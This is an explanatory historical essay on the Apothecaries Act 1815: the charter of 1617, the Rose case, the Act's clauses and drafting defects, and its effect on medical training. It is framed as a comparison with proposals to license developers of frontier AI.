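# The Apothecaries Act of 1815 and the case for licensing AI developers

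## What do licensing and self-regulation mean, and who were the apothecaries?

The Apothecaries Act 1815, passed by the United Kingdom Parliament, made it an offence to begin practising as an apothecary in England and Wales without a licence from the Society of Apothecaries, a London guild. An apothecary prescribed, prepared and sold medicines, and was most people's ordinary doctor. Medicine was changing, a mistake could kill, and few patients could tell a competent man from an ignorant one. Parliament responded by giving a body of practitioners control over who could enter the occupation. Some people now propose a licence for the engineers and researchers who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their work also changes fast, may be dangerous and is hard for outsiders to judge.

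Those engineers mostly work for frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Perhaps a dozen such companies exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Five arrangements and who runs them

People use the word "licensing" for several arrangements that differ in who holds the permission and in what the law forbids to everyone else.

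| Arrangement | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A qualification that people may hold but do not need in order to work | A personal trainer's certificate: anyone may coach a client without one |
| Protected title | A job title that only registered people may use, while the work itself stays open to all | "Architect" in Britain: anyone may design a house, but only a registered person may use the title in business |
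| Occupational licence | Legal permission, given to an individual, without which doing certain work is an offence | A taxi driver's licence |
| Company licence | Permission given to an organisation to carry on an activity | A bank's permission to take deposits: the cashier needs no licence of her own |
| Model approval | Permission to train, release or use one particular AI model | The nearest equivalent is the approval that a new type of car needs before it goes on sale |

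Certification and protected titles give customers information but leave them free to hire someone who lacks the certificate or title. An occupational licence, such as the one the 1815 Act created, removes that choice by making it an offence to do the work without a licence.

"Licensing AI developers" can mean an occupational licence, a company licence or a model approval, partly because "developer" can mean either a person who writes software or the firm that employs her. An engineer who lost an occupational licence could not do the licensed work for any employer, but if her employer lost a company licence, she could move to a competitor. A regulator deciding on a model approval might test the system without assessing the engineer. A country can also use all three, as many do in medicine, where the hospital needs permission to operate, the surgeon needs a licence and each new drug needs approval.

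In professional self-regulation, members of an occupation set its rules, examine newcomers and discipline one another. They can do this without a statute. Associations of counsellors in Britain, for example, can expel a member for misconduct, but the expelled counsellor may go on seeing clients because no law reserves the work or the title. If a statute backs the professional body, its refusal to admit someone can keep that person out of the occupation. Dentistry works this way in many American states, where practising dentists hold most of the seats on the licensing board. Licensing can also exist without self-regulation. In England, local councils license taxi drivers, and the drivers do not set the test themselves.

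The Society of Apothecaries was somewhere between these positions before 1815. Its royal charter, a grant of powers from the Crown, gave it authority over apothecaries in London and for seven miles around.

### Physicians, surgeons and apothecaries

English medicine had three branches, in a clear order of rank. *The origin of the general practitioner* (Loudon, 1983) describes physicians as university men who treated internal disorders, and surgeons as craftsmen who treated external disorders and anything that needed work with the hands. It describes apothecaries as tradesmen whose legal role was at first to make up what physicians prescribed.

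Each branch had its own body in London. Henry VIII founded the College of Physicians in 1518 and gave it power to license everyone who practised "physic", or internal medicine, within seven miles of the city. It could fine or imprison those who practised without its permission. The surgeons shared a company with the barbers from 1540 to 1745 and gained a Royal College in 1800. The apothecaries belonged to the Grocers' Company until 1617. An Act of 1540 allowed the College of Physicians to enter any apothecary's shop in London and have defective drugs destroyed, and the physicians still claimed authority over the apothecaries after 1617.

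In law, the physicians' power extended far beyond London. In 1523 Parliament required everyone practising physic in England to pass an examination before the College, unless he held a full medical degree from Oxford or Cambridge. Burnby, in *The Place of the Apothecary in the Evolution of Medical Practice*, calls the clause completely ineffective, because the College had very few members and no organisation outside the capital. An Act of 1511, which let bishops license physicians and surgeons, also stayed in force. Bishops usually licensed men who had already practised for years, and the licences had little to do with medical knowledge.

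The ranks describe practitioners' titles better than their daily work. Very few surgeons could live by surgery alone because there were too few surgical cases, and Loudon estimates that the great majority treated at least three medical cases for every surgical one. Apothecaries did simple operations rather than lose the fee to a rival. Richard Smith, a surgeon in Bristol, counted 35 apothecaries and 20 surgeons in the city in about 1793. Eight or ten of the surgeons thought it beneath them to put "apothecary" on their doors, but most of them still prescribed and dispensed medicines. Smith himself had "Surgeon" painted on his front door and "Surgeon and Apothecary" on the back one.

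By the late eighteenth century many practitioners were in effect surgeon-apothecaries, who did some of every kind of medical work. They were the forerunners of the general practitioner, a term Loudon finds in use only after 1800.

### The charter of 1617

The London apothecaries spent about thirty years trying to leave the Grocers' Company. In 1588 they asked Elizabeth I for a monopoly on preparing and selling medicines, but she did not grant it. James I gave the Grocers a new charter in 1606 with the apothecaries' name in the title, but the apothecaries still had no seats on the company's governing body. A bill to separate them failed when Parliament was dissolved in 1611, and a second attempt failed the same way in 1614, according to the British Society for the History of Medicine's *Apothecaries’ 400th Anniversary* (2017). Gideon de Laune, apothecary to the queen, led the campaign.

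The apothecaries appealed to public safety, telling the king that unskilled people were making and selling corrupt medicines in and around London. The Crown's law officers and two royal physicians agreed, and blamed the grocers' ignorance of the art and merchants' habit of competing on price at the expense of quality. Paris and Fonblanque, in *Medical Jurisprudence*, printed a Latin text of the charter, which includes a long complaint about "empirics" (untrained healers) and the danger their compounds posed to the king's subjects. This text is dated May 1615, so it is probably an earlier draft than the one the king sealed. Burnby suspects the apothecaries had another motive, which was to control their own trade. Merchants dominated the older London companies, and the felt-makers, glovers and pin-makers had all broken away from such companies for that reason.

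The physicians supported the separation because they expected to control the new body. The first draft of the charter, in 1614, went a long way towards giving them that:

- An apothecary would serve a seven-year apprenticeship, pass an examination before both the College and the new company, and obtain a licence to keep a shop.
- The two bodies would keep registers of licensed physicians and apothecaries and inspect every apothecary's shop at least four times a year.
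- The company could make no by-laws without senior physicians in the room.

Every interested party objected to something, and the charter went through two more drafts before it passed the Great Seal on 6 December 1617. Sir Francis Bacon, one of the Crown's law officers, prepared the third draft. The sealed version had no registers and a much weaker oath of obedience, and it didn't forbid an apothecary from giving advice or medicine to a patient on his own account. Some historians of the Society think Bacon, who disliked physicians, did this on purpose.

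The charter gave the apothecaries their protected trade. According to the *History and Antiquities of the Worshipful Society of Apothecaries*, it barred the grocers and all other City companies from keeping an apothecary's shop within seven miles of London, and required anyone who kept one there to have served at least seven years' apprenticeship to an apothecary. The Society could also examine people practising as apothecaries in that area and search their shops.

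The physicians kept trying to recover what they had lost in the drafting. In the 1630s the College demanded that apothecaries submit all their wares for testing before sale, and the Society replied that the physicians were not competent to judge them. In 1640 referees appointed by the king's council largely sided with the College, and the Society nearly lost its independence, but the approach of the Civil War ended the matter.

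### The Rose case

Apothecaries constantly treated patients without a physician, but whether they could lawfully do so remained unsettled for most of the century. From 1665 apothecaries and physicians fought a pamphlet war over it, and in 1701 the College took William Rose, a member of the Society, to court for practising physic without its licence.

Rose's patient was a butcher named John Seale. The jury found that Rose had no licence from the College, had consulted no physician and had taken no fee for advice. He had made up several medicines at Seale's request and sold them to him as suitable for his illness. The jury left the judges to decide whether this was practising physic. The Court of Queen's Bench held that it was and gave judgment against Rose for £5, the penalty for one month.

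The House of Lords reversed that judgment on 15 March 1704 (1703 under the calendar of the time). The official entry in *House of Lords Journal Volume 17*, on British History Online, contains the jury's findings and the reversal but no reasons. Burnby reports that the peers thought the earlier judgment contrary to custom, and the apothecaries' advice and treatment a benefit to the public. Physicians were also few, and most people could not afford them. Seale's bill had come to £50, but Rose's counsel, Samuel Dodd, said he was speaking for all the poor people of England.

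UK Parliament's *Rose v. College of Physicians (In Error)* describes the decision as the end of the College's monopoly on practising medicine, though in practice the College probably had little of that monopoly left. The jurors had been unsure whether Rose's work counted as practising physic, and Burnby takes their doubt as a sign of how far the public had come to accept apothecaries who prescribed. In 1694 the apothecaries' counsel had claimed that they handled nineteen-twentieths of medical practice in London, but he was arguing their case and the figure may be too high.

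After 1704 an apothecary could diagnose, advise and prescribe, however serious the illness, but he could charge only for the medicine. This gave him a reason to dispense a lot of it, and Watson-Williams, in *The Thirty-Third Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, describes apothecaries supplying enormous quantities, with each dose in its own phial. Burnby dates the end of the restriction on charging to a court case of 1830.

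The ruling did not make the law clear to apothecaries. In January 1812 a medical journal printed *Questions on the Legal Claims of Apothecaries*, a letter about a recent case in which a judge had remarked that apothecaries were entitled to payment only for their medicines, not for attending patients. The correspondent asked whether a country apothecary could charge for a journey, and whether apothecaries had any legal right to visit the sick and prescribe for them. He added that very few apothecaries knew their legal position.

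### Druggists and the reach of the guild

As the apothecaries moved into medicine, shopkeepers called chemists and druggists took over their old business of making and selling medicines. The number of chemists and druggists grew from about the time of the Rose case. They competed with the Society's members and with the Society itself, which also traded in drugs and held the contracts to supply the navy.

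The Society tried several times to bring the druggists under control. In 1721 it proposed regulating pharmacy jointly with the College, which declined. Three years later the physicians obtained an Act that let them search druggists' shops. The apothecaries opposed it, arguing that physicians could not recognise a bad drug, and it expired in 1730. In the late 1740s the Society promoted a bill to make everyone who prepared and kept medicines for sale within its seven-mile jurisdiction, including druggists, take an examination and join the Society. That bill also failed, partly because the physicians tried to revive their own Act at the same time.

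The best surviving figures on how much the guild controlled come from the inquiry into the bill. John Staples, the Society's beadle, testified that its searchers visited some 700 apothecaries' and chemists' shops a year, and that at least half belonged to men outside the Society. His count left out druggists' shops, which the searchers did not visit. Another witness thought that two-thirds of the drugs used in the country came from London and that chemists and druggists handled most of the trade. So even within seven miles of its hall, where its charter had legal force, the Society's members did not make up most of the market.

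Competition became severe in the 1790s, when dispensing chemists multiplied and undercut the apothecaries on price. William Broderip, an apothecary in Bristol, earned £6,900 in 1798, which was more than most physicians made. Almost all of it came from dispensing, and a few years later he was bankrupt. In 1794 a group of apothecaries founded the General Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain to fight the chemists, but it did not last long and achieved little.

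Outside London the Society had no authority, and local guilds were a poor substitute. No provincial town was large enough to support a guild of apothecaries alone. In Canterbury they shared a fellowship with grocers, chandlers and fishmongers, and in Norwich, after 1622, they shared a company with tanners. Only about a quarter of England's 200 towns had any organised guilds in 1689. Where records survive, as in Chester, they deteriorate so badly after about 1720 that Burnby infers a collapse in the guilds' power. Parliament weakened apprenticeship further by letting former soldiers and sailors set up in trade without serving an apprenticeship. An Act of 1763 extended the privilege to their wives and children, and lawyers advised the surgeons' company that it could not stop those who took up surgery.

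In May 1815, with its bill before Parliament, the Society published a statement in a medical journal's news column, *Medical and Philosophical Intelligence*. It argued that the church and the law were protected while medicine alone "has been left entirely unguarded", even though apothecaries cared for more than nine-tenths of the community. The Society was arguing for its own powers, and its statement did not mention three centuries of charters and statutes restricting medical practice. But hardly anyone was enforcing them. A man who wanted to open an apothecary's shop in Birmingham in 1814 did not need an examination, a licence or anyone's permission.

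## What did the Apothecaries Act of 1815 require, and who shaped it?

The campaign for a licence began in 1812 with a proposed increase in the duty on glass, which threatened to raise the price of the phials that apothecaries sent out in large numbers. The apothecaries of London met to discuss it at the Crown and Anchor tavern on 3 July, and George Man Burrows chaired the meeting. Their resolutions dealt only with the price of phials. According to *Book Reviews* (November 1812), a medical journal's notice of three pamphlets on the apothecaries' troubles, the meeting was also meant to serve a more serious purpose, to find out how far druggists had taken over the apothecaries' business and how to drive them back. The meeting elected a committee of twenty, and the journal expected the committee to propose a method.

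### The failed bill of 1813

The pamphleteers disagreed about the remedy. One, who signed himself Pharmacopola Verus, complained that every market town now had at least one druggist who practised medicine. He wanted apothecaries to buy only from druggists who gave up the retail trade, a step that would need no law. Another, "A True Surgeon", wanted an authoritative body to examine and license candidates. Those with a licence could go to court to recover reasonable charges for "skill and attendance". He argued that an apothecary who was paid for visits could sometimes leave out the drugs and attend to the patient's diet.

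Burrows and his allies chose to pursue legislation. They formed an association of apothecaries and surgeon-apothecaries from across England and Wales, and their bill went before Parliament in the 1813 session.

Some of the objections came from people who wanted to see the apothecaries' condition improve, such as Senex, who wrote *Impolicy of the Apothecaries' Bill* (1813) as a retired practitioner. Under the bill, an apothecary would need an annual licence for himself and for every dispenser he kept, and Senex thought most were too poor to pay for it. Each new apprentice's indenture, the contract that bound him to his master, would carry a £25 stamp duty, which Senex expected to stop country practitioners from getting apprentices at all. He also thought the bill so hostile to chemists and druggists that they were bound to oppose it, and he advised the apothecaries to reach an agreement with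 them.

Physicians feared for their incomes. In January 1813 Censorinus argued in *To Sir Francis Milman, President of the Royal College of Physicians* that apothecaries already had surgery, pharmacy and midwifery, and that a legal right to fees would help them take internal medicine as well, when many physicians could barely support a family. He conceded one of the apothecaries' main grievances, writing that many physicians he knew had for years sent all their prescriptions to druggists, whom they regarded as the true apothecaries.

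The campaigners asked both Royal Colleges for help. *Medical Reform* (1840), a journal article, records that both declined because they disdained any connection with pharmacy. In a statement that *Medical and Philosophical Intelligence* printed in May 1815, the Society of Apothecaries instead reported that the College of Physicians approved of the bill's general principles but insisted that only the Society should hold the powers. Both accounts may be right, because the College could refuse to share in licensing apothecaries and still have a firm view about who should do it.

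The sponsors withdrew the bill. The Society said it covered too many subjects for Parliament to entertain. *To G. M. Burrows, Esq. Chairman of the Committee of Apothecaries* (1813) called the bill "fraught with absurdity" but regretted that it fell so early, because a full debate would have settled the rank and duties of each branch of medicine. The Act of 1815 did not settle them either.

### What each interest obtained in 1815

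After the withdrawal, the Society took up the cause. Its leaders decided that their charter from James I already contained nearly everything necessary, provided that Parliament extended it to all of England and Wales and added a few powers. The new bill therefore amended a London guild's charter instead of creating a new public body. The Society as an institution came to reform late, and on terms that the physicians had suggested. Its own modern history, *Medical Reform and Development*, places its members at the forefront of the reform movement between 1810 and 1814, which may well be true of individual members.

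The *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* (Irish Statute Book) was an Irish precedent. It provided for a Dublin corporation of apothecaries, certificates, apprenticeships of at least seven years, and a £20 penalty that the corporation could recover for its own use.

The Society submitted its clauses to the College of Physicians and, at the College's recommendation, added one more, which became section 5. It declared that every apothecary had a duty to prepare "with exactness" and dispense whatever a lawfully licensed physician prescribed, meaning one licensed by the College or by Oxford or Cambridge. Paris and Fonblanque's digest in *Collectanea Medica* (1823) gives the procedure. A physician whose prescription an apothecary had refused or made up badly had 21 days to complain to a magistrate. The apothecary forfeited £5 for a first offence and £10 for a second. For a third he lost his certificate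 and could not get another until he gave security for good behaviour.

Holloway's *The Apothecaries' Act, 1815*, the most detailed modern study of the Act's consequences, argues that the physicians also secured the five-year apprenticeship. The House of Commons struck the clause out and the House of Lords put it back. Holloway holds that the College insisted on it, against the wishes of both the Commons and the Society, because five years behind a counter would mark the general practitioner as a tradesman. His evidence is testimony to a parliamentary committee in 1834 and an article of 1840, both long after the event. The Society had itself proposed "an apprenticeship for a moderate term of years" in May 1815, so it cannot have opposed apprenticeship from the start. *Book Reviews* (June 1817), a notice of a pamphlet by Burrows, reports that the five-year rule got into the Act unintentionally.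 Several people close to the Society evidently disliked the final clause, but it is less certain than Holloway suggests who wanted it there.

Chemists and druggists obtained a complete exemption. Section 28 let everyone in the trade, then or later, carry on "buying, preparing, compounding, dispensing, and vending drugs", wholesale and retail, exactly as before the Act. Holloway explains the clause as a concession in return for their silence in Parliament. It was a major concession, because many druggists had been visiting and prescribing for patients before 1815, and the campaign had started as an attempt to stop them.

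The College of Surgeons did not ask for any provisions in the Act, though many of its members were in general practice. These members had been free to dispense medicines, but after August 1815 newcomers needed the apothecaries' certificate to do so. According to *Medical Reform*, the College was to blame because it had enough influence to get its members an exemption but neglected to use it.

### How a man got the certificate

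From 1 August 1815, newcomers needed a certificate from the Court of Examiners as their licence to practise. The Society appointed the court's twelve members. The Abbey Newsletter's *Certification of Apothecaries in 1815* (1982) reprints the main clauses. A candidate had to be at least 21 and to have served an apprenticeship of at least five years to an apothecary. He also had to produce testimonials of "a sufficient Medical Education" and of good moral conduct, and give notice to the Society's clerk. The court then examined him on his skill in "the Science and Practice of Medicine" and on his fitness to practise. If it refused him, he could apply again.

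Parliament set a five-year apprenticeship but left the examiners to decide what education was sufficient. Within weeks they had drawn up their first regulations, printed in *Medical and Philosophical Intelligence* in September 1815, which required Latin, six courses of lectures and six months' attendance at a hospital, infirmary or dispensary. The examiners could revise these requirements whenever medicine changed, but they needed Parliament to change the length of the apprenticeship.

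Assistants who made up medicines for an apothecary needed a cheaper certificate of their own, unless they already held such a post or had served a five-year apprenticeship. Either the court or a panel of five apothecaries in the country could examine them.

The Act attached a sum of money to almost every step:

| Occasion | Sum |
|---|---|
| Certificate to practise in London or within ten miles of it | 10 guineas (£10 10s.) |
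| Certificate to practise anywhere else in England or Wales | 6 guineas (£6 6s.) |
| Assistant's certificate | 2 guineas (£2 2s.) |
| Practising without a certificate | £20 for each offence |
| Acting as an assistant without a certificate | £5 for each offence |
| Keeping bad drugs in the shop | £5, then £10, then £20 for each later offence |
| Refusing or spoiling a physician's prescription | £5, then £10, then loss of the certificate |

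A man paid for his certificate once, when he received it. The annual licence and the £25 stamp duty of 1813 had been dropped. All the certificate money went to the Society's master and wardens to spend as they saw fit. The abstract of the Act in *Medical and Philosophical Intelligence* for October 1815 records that they also took half of every penalty, and the informer took the other half. Each year the Society had to publish a list of the people it had licensed and where they lived, so that a patient or a rival could look a man up.

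The Act also extended the Society's old power to search shops. Two or more qualified searchers could enter any apothecary's shop in England or Wales during the day and destroy any drugs they found stale, corrupt or harmful. In and around London, searchers had to have been members of the Society for at least ten years. Elsewhere, they had to be practising apothecaries. Paris and Fonblanque wrote that they needed ten years in practice, but the abstract of 1815 says five. Ten is more likely, because Burrows, one of the first examiners, also wrote of ten years when he described the country panels.

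### Existing practitioners and students

Anyone practising as an apothecary on 1 August 1815 could continue without a certificate for the rest of his career, however little he knew. Exempting people already in an occupation is now called grandfathering.

Students had no such protection, although in May 1815 the Society had assured the public that the bill guarded against any retrospective effect on people who had begun their medical studies. Burrows later traced the failure to a parenthesis that was in the original bill but missing from the Act. It had exempted anyone already bound by indentures or following a course of medical education. He called the omission a "grievous oversight".

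Protests reached the medical journals within weeks. One pupil, in the last year of a three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship, now faced another year and a half, which he had planned to spend at hospitals and lectures. Another correspondent warned that masters could demand exorbitant sums to extend an apprenticeship. In *Remarks on the Apothecaries' Act* (December 1815), an apprentice wrote that he had stayed at school until he was nearly seventeen because he understood that four years with a master would be enough.

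### Fines, fees and drafting mistakes

In March 1816 Burrows sent the Society's governing council a list of defects in the Act. Section 26, on the recovery of penalties, lacked two words. He took this to mean that nobody could recover a penalty of £5 or less, including the fine on uncertified assistants and the fine for a first offence of keeping bad drugs. No assistant had yet applied for a certificate. The Act also did not make it an offence for an apothecary to employ an uncertified assistant.

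Burrows also thought the penalties were contrary to sense and justice, because a man who practised without any examination risked £20, while a licensed apothecary who mishandled three prescriptions could lose his livelihood.

Section 21 also penalised newcomers who lacked the certificate, without the need for a prosecution. An apothecary who sued a patient over an unpaid bill had to prove that he held the certificate or had been in practice by 1 August 1815. A patient who refused to pay could therefore demand this proof if sued, at no cost to the Society.

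Accounts of this section differ on whether it covered payment for visits. According to the abstract of October 1815, an uncertified newcomer could not recover charges for "medicines or attendance". The historian Bernice Hamilton later read the section as giving licensed apothecaries a right to attendance fees. Holloway points out that the statute does not mention attendance. It refers only to "charges", the word that appears in The Abbey Newsletter's summary of the section. The abstract fairly describes what an unlicensed man lost, since a bar on all charges would include charges for visits. But Hamilton's reading does not follow from the section, which did not let licensed apothecaries charge for anything new.

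Judges later allowed apothecaries to charge for their skill, as the reformers had wanted. In 1829 Chief Justice Best held that an apothecary could charge for attendance if he charged nothing for the medicines, and a case in 1830 ended the old restriction.

The Act's most serious gap was that it never defined an apothecary. Its only description of his duties was the physicians' clause about making up prescriptions. In 1826 *The Lancet*, a new and combative medical journal, therefore argued that a man could legally visit, prescribe and dispense as long as he did not call himself an apothecary. Burrows had asked for a definition ten years earlier, but Parliament did not supply one. The courts had to decide case by case whom the Act covered.

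### Who the examiners were

The Society's governing council, the Court of Assistants, chose the twelve examiners. They served renewable one-year terms, but the council could remove them at any time. They had to meet at the Society's hall at least once a week, whether or not anyone had applied, and any seven could act for the whole group.

An examiner had to have been a member of the Society for at least ten years. A man who passed the examination became a licentiate, who could practise but was not a member and had no say in the Society's affairs. Witnesses told the parliamentary committee of 1834 that men gained membership by inheriting it from a father (patrimony) or by buying it. Holloway notes that the ten-year rule shut out ordinary licentiates and every other branch of the profession. Burrows told the same committee that the Society "have not had so good a court as they might have had".

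Burrows described the court's first day in the pamphlet that *Book Reviews* summarised in 1817. Some of the men the Society had summoned did not know the Act existed until they were asked to take the oath. They stood in a row, heard the clerk read the oath, kissed the book and walked out without explanation. In the next room a Mr Simons, who also sat on the Court of Assistants, took the chair before anyone had elected him. He then announced that the council had appointed his son-in-law, a Mr Watson, as the examiners' secretary. Burrows had quarrelled with his colleagues by the time he published this, and the reviewer thought him indiscreet, but he considered all the examiners fit for the office and praised Watson's conduct.

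His account also shows how little the examiners controlled. The council set their pay and informed them through their chairman, and they had no funds of their own. When Burrows suggested an annual prize for students, he expected the council to object and proposed that the twelve examiners pay for it themselves. He persuaded the court to declare that the Act contained numerous errors, but the court would not ask the council for a committee to correct them. He wrote to the council himself and got no reply.

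The Society earned income from the certificate fees. Holloway reports fewer than 200 candidates a year at first and as many as 400 or 500 later. If 400 passed in a year, even the lower fee would have brought in about £2,500. The Society was also still trading in drugs, and *A Statement of Circumstances Connected with the Apothecaries' Act, and Its Administration* (1817) dismissed its leaders as a "narrow-minded junto of Medico-Merchants".

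### A reform or a monopoly?

Mid-twentieth-century historians mostly treated the Act as an achievement. Carr-Saunders and Wilson, in their 1933 history of the professions, called it remarkable and thought it ahead of its time. F. N. L. Poynter described it in 1958 as the first triumph of a reforming spirit among the apothecaries, and Hamilton believed it did "an immense amount of good". This reading accepts the Act's stated purpose. The preamble to section 7 describes "wholly ignorant" people practising as apothecaries and endangering the lives of the community, and the Act required new entrants to prove their competence to an examining board.

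Holloway rejects this view. He sees in the Act "a closer affinity to a Stuart patent of monopoly" than to the free-market legislation of its day. James I and Charles I used such patents to give one person or company the exclusive right to a trade. He argues that the Act's real function was to preserve the old ranking of physician, surgeon and apothecary and to keep the general practitioner at the bottom. He points out that if the apprenticeship had been essential to public safety, Parliament would hardly have exempted everyone already in practice or let men without one treat patients in Scotland, Ireland, the army and the navy.

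The clauses support much of this, since the Act rested on a guild's charter, gave physicians a quick remedy against apothecaries and tied entry to a tradesman's training. It is harder to show that the College of Physicians designed the whole arrangement. In May 1815 the Society had planned for the College's president, or fellows he chose, to sit with the examiners, but the Act contains no such provision. Section 14 also required the examiners to test candidates in the practice of medicine, which fits poorly with an aim of confining them to making up other men's prescriptions. The Society had its own reasons to want the Act, which gave it fees, a national jurisdiction and control over who examined. Even so, Burrows recalled in 1834 that its leaders "had not prepared their minds" for such extensive privileges.

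Contemporaries were just as divided. The journal that printed the abstract in October 1815 called the Act perhaps the most important that Parliament had ever passed on the practice of medicine, and hoped it would make medical education more respectable as well as more expensive. A decade later *The Lancet* described it as "projected by avarice, supported by intrigue, and enacted by ignorance". The association behind the 1813 bill was still meeting at the Crown and Anchor in July 1826. According to its report for that year, printed in *Intelligence, Etc* (1826), its committees had been trying since 1815 to extend the law's "salutary provisions" and remedy its "glaring defects".

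## Did the Act improve medical training?

Medical training in England improved a good deal between 1815 and the 1830s, and the Society's examiners probably deserve much of the credit for what students learned about internal medicine. The five-year apprenticeship, which the examiners could not shorten, kept many students in a shop when they might have been at school or in a hospital.

### Training before the Act

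*Early Medical Education in England* reports that in 1805 Edward Harrison, a physician, investigated every medical practitioner in Lincolnshire and found that 90 per cent had no proper training. Lincolnshire had no large towns, and Harrison was campaigning for medical reform, so the figure is probably worse than the national one. According to the same article, probably no more than half of those attending the sick nationally had any medical education beyond an apprenticeship.

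Patients did not necessarily mind if a practitioner had no licence or degree. *Charitable Knowledge* (1996), a history of London's hospital pupils, argues that experience and acceptance by the community could help a medical career in the eighteenth century as much as either qualification.

Apprentices who went on to London mostly studied surgery. According to the Society's reply to the surgeons of Edinburgh, which a medical journal printed as *Intelligence* in July 1833, the typical student attended one or two courses of lectures on anatomy and one on surgery, and followed a hospital surgeon for a few months. Few attended lectures on medicine, and fewer still on chemistry. In 1814 only 38 pupils attended the physicians' practice at seven London hospitals, although most of the cases they would later treat were medical.

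### How the examiners tested a candidate

A candidate first handed in his certificates of training and character. The twelve examiners met every Friday, and Holloway finds that they were rarely absent. The examination was entirely oral until 1840.

They began with Latin. The candidate translated part of a medical text, some physicians' prescriptions and passages from the London Pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug recipes. The examiners would go no further until he had satisfied them, though Holloway thinks that they were easily satisfied. By 1833 the other subjects were:

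- chemistry
- materia medica (the sources and properties of drugs) and therapeutics
- botany
- anatomy and physiology
- the principles and practice of medicine, including the diseases of children and of pregnant women

The examiners divided into groups of three. One led the questioning of each candidate, and the other two could join in. They were supposed to cover every subject, which took between an hour and a half and an hour and three-quarters. In 1830–31 they saw 465 candidates, or about nine each Friday, so each group would have examined two or three.

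If the group of three examiners was satisfied, the candidate passed. If not, examiners from the other groups questioned him too, and he failed only if a majority of all the examiners, at least seven, agreed. The rule protected candidates from a single harsh examiner, but it probably also let some weak candidates through.

The examiners recorded the name of every man they failed and the reasons, and in 1833 the Society offered to show these books to Parliament. It also barred medical school teachers from becoming examiners, but in the Scottish universities professors examined their own pupils.

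### Weak candidates and a longer syllabus

The early candidates disappointed at least one examiner, Burrows. In an 1817 pamphlet, which *Book Reviews* quoted at length that June, he wrote that the court had rejected many in its first ten months and passed others who were "by no means so perfect as could be desired". He found them weakest in chemistry, pharmacy and materia medica, the subjects an apothecary's shop should have taught them. Candidates kept pleading that they had never seen the raw materials because their masters bought tinctures ready-made and drugs already powdered. According to the Society's figures, the court failed only 12 of 185 candidates in its first year, so either Burrows considered a dozen or fewer rejections "many" or the court passed a lot of men he would have failed.

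Fewer than half of the examiners supported his plan for an annual prize, with which he hoped to draw students towards these subjects.

The pamphlet grew out of a quarrel over a leaked letter. On 1 January 1817 two medical journals printed one of Burrows's unanswered letters to the Society's council about the Act's defects. Someone had sent it to them anonymously. The council's members suspected Burrows, and he had to appear before the court to explain the leak. His own account then went out with an issue of the *London Medical Repository*, a journal he helped to edit.

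*A Statement of Circumstances Connected with the Apothecaries' Act, and Its Administration*, a short notice of the pamphlet, took Burrows's side entirely. The longer review in *Book Reviews* was less sympathetic. The reviewer asked how many men who had passed brilliantly at the Royal Colleges could face an examination in so many subjects in one day, and was not surprised that candidates of 21 fell short. Burrows makes a good case that the council was secretive and slow. His evidence about the candidates reveals more about their apprenticeships than about the examiners, who had only just begun to set requirements.

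Those requirements soon grew. A student who began his lectures in or after January 1831 needed at least two years of lectures and hospital practice, with fourteen courses instead of the original six. He had to take two courses each in chemistry, materia medica, anatomy and physiology, anatomical demonstration, the practice of medicine, and midwifery with the diseases of women and children, and one each in botany and forensic medicine. A course in chemistry, materia medica or medicine had to contain at least 45 lectures.

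He also had to follow a physician's practice for twelve months at a hospital with at least sixty beds and a course of clinical lectures, or for fifteen months at one without such lectures. He could begin this only after a year of lectures. Holloway judges that the next regulations, in force from October 1835, compared favourably even with the curriculum of the Scottish universities.

The examiners checked that the teaching took place. They scrutinised the qualifications of lecturers who applied for recognition, inspected hospitals and schools, and kept a register of which lectures each student was attending and where. By 1834 they had approved about 100 hospitals and 43 schools.

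The examination became harder as well. These totals come from the yearly figures that the Society published in 1833, with each year running from August to July:

| Years | Candidates examined | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–20 | 1,146 | 75 | 6.5% |
| 1820–25 | 1,817 | 117 | 6.4% |
| 1825–30 | 2,353 | 311 | 13.2% |
| 1830–32 | 911 | 177 | 19.4% |

Candidates had more training by the end of this period than at the start, so the rise in failures almost certainly reflects a stricter test. The Society said it had deliberately kept its early examinations narrower to avoid a sudden change. The general practitioners' association, however, said in its report for 1826, printed in *Intelligence, Etc*, that the Society had reorganised its court and improved its examinations "under the dread of losing their cherished Act altogether". The association had long criticised the Society,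 but the timing supports its account, because the failure rate barely moved for ten years and then doubled in the next five.

By 1834 the Society's examination had a good reputation. That year the physician Sir David Barry told the House of Commons Select Committee on Medical Education that it was "by far the most comprehensive examination in London". Sir Henry Halford, president of the College of Physicians, said the Society had administered the Act extremely well and had "amazingly raised" the character of general practitioners. Halford's college had supported the Act, so praise from an opponent carries more weight. G. J. Guthrie, president of the College of Surgeons, called the Act "oppressive and tyrannical" in a memorandum, but still commended the "admirable manner" in which the Society had done its duty.

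### What the statute held back

Apprentices often left school at 14 or 15. John Davies, a physician at the Hertford infirmary, complained in 1844 that a boy was then "immured for five years behind the counter" to learn what he could pick up in six months when he was older. Another writer, in 1833, thought one year was enough. The preface to the Society's regulations called a classical education "indispensably necessary" and also recommended mathematics, French and German. A boy who had left school at 14 was unlikely to have learned much of this, and Holloway concludes that all the Society's attempts to raise its candidates' general education failed because of the apprenticeship.

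Apprentices were useful to their masters regardless of what they learned. *Pharmaceutical History and Its Sources in the Wellcome Collections* cites evidence to the 1834 committee that the person dispensing medicines in an apothecary's shop was often a "raw boy" just out of school. A royal commission on the Scottish universities had called apprenticeships "nurseries of idleness and ignorance" in 1831. According to Loudon, the reformers had already put the five-year term in their own bill because apothecaries had trouble getting apprentices, and he considers it the worst feature of that bill. If he is right about the motive, the clause had more to do with supplying cheap labour than with education.

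The Society defended apprenticeship on two grounds. It pointed out that half of all deaths were of children under five or people over seventy, two groups that hospitals rarely admitted. General practitioners treated them at home, where an apprentice could watch. The Society also thought that youths between 16 and 21 needed the moral control of a master's household. The first argument is a good reason for a student to spend some time with a working practitioner, but it does not explain why the apprenticeship had to last five years. The Society said it had no intention of discussing the length.

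The examiners softened the rule by counting hospital training towards the five years. But they could never increase the time at medical school as much as advances in medicine required.

The examiners also could not test candidates in midwifery, although nearly all general practitioners and most of the examiners delivered babies. John Bacot, who spoke for the Society before the 1834 committee, said the examiners asked for certificates of midwifery lectures and questioned candidates "up to the very point of labour". They had to stop there because delivering a child counted as a surgical operation and the Act covered only the apothecary's work. The practitioners' association had petitioned Parliament unsuccessfully in 1826 for proper midwifery examinations.

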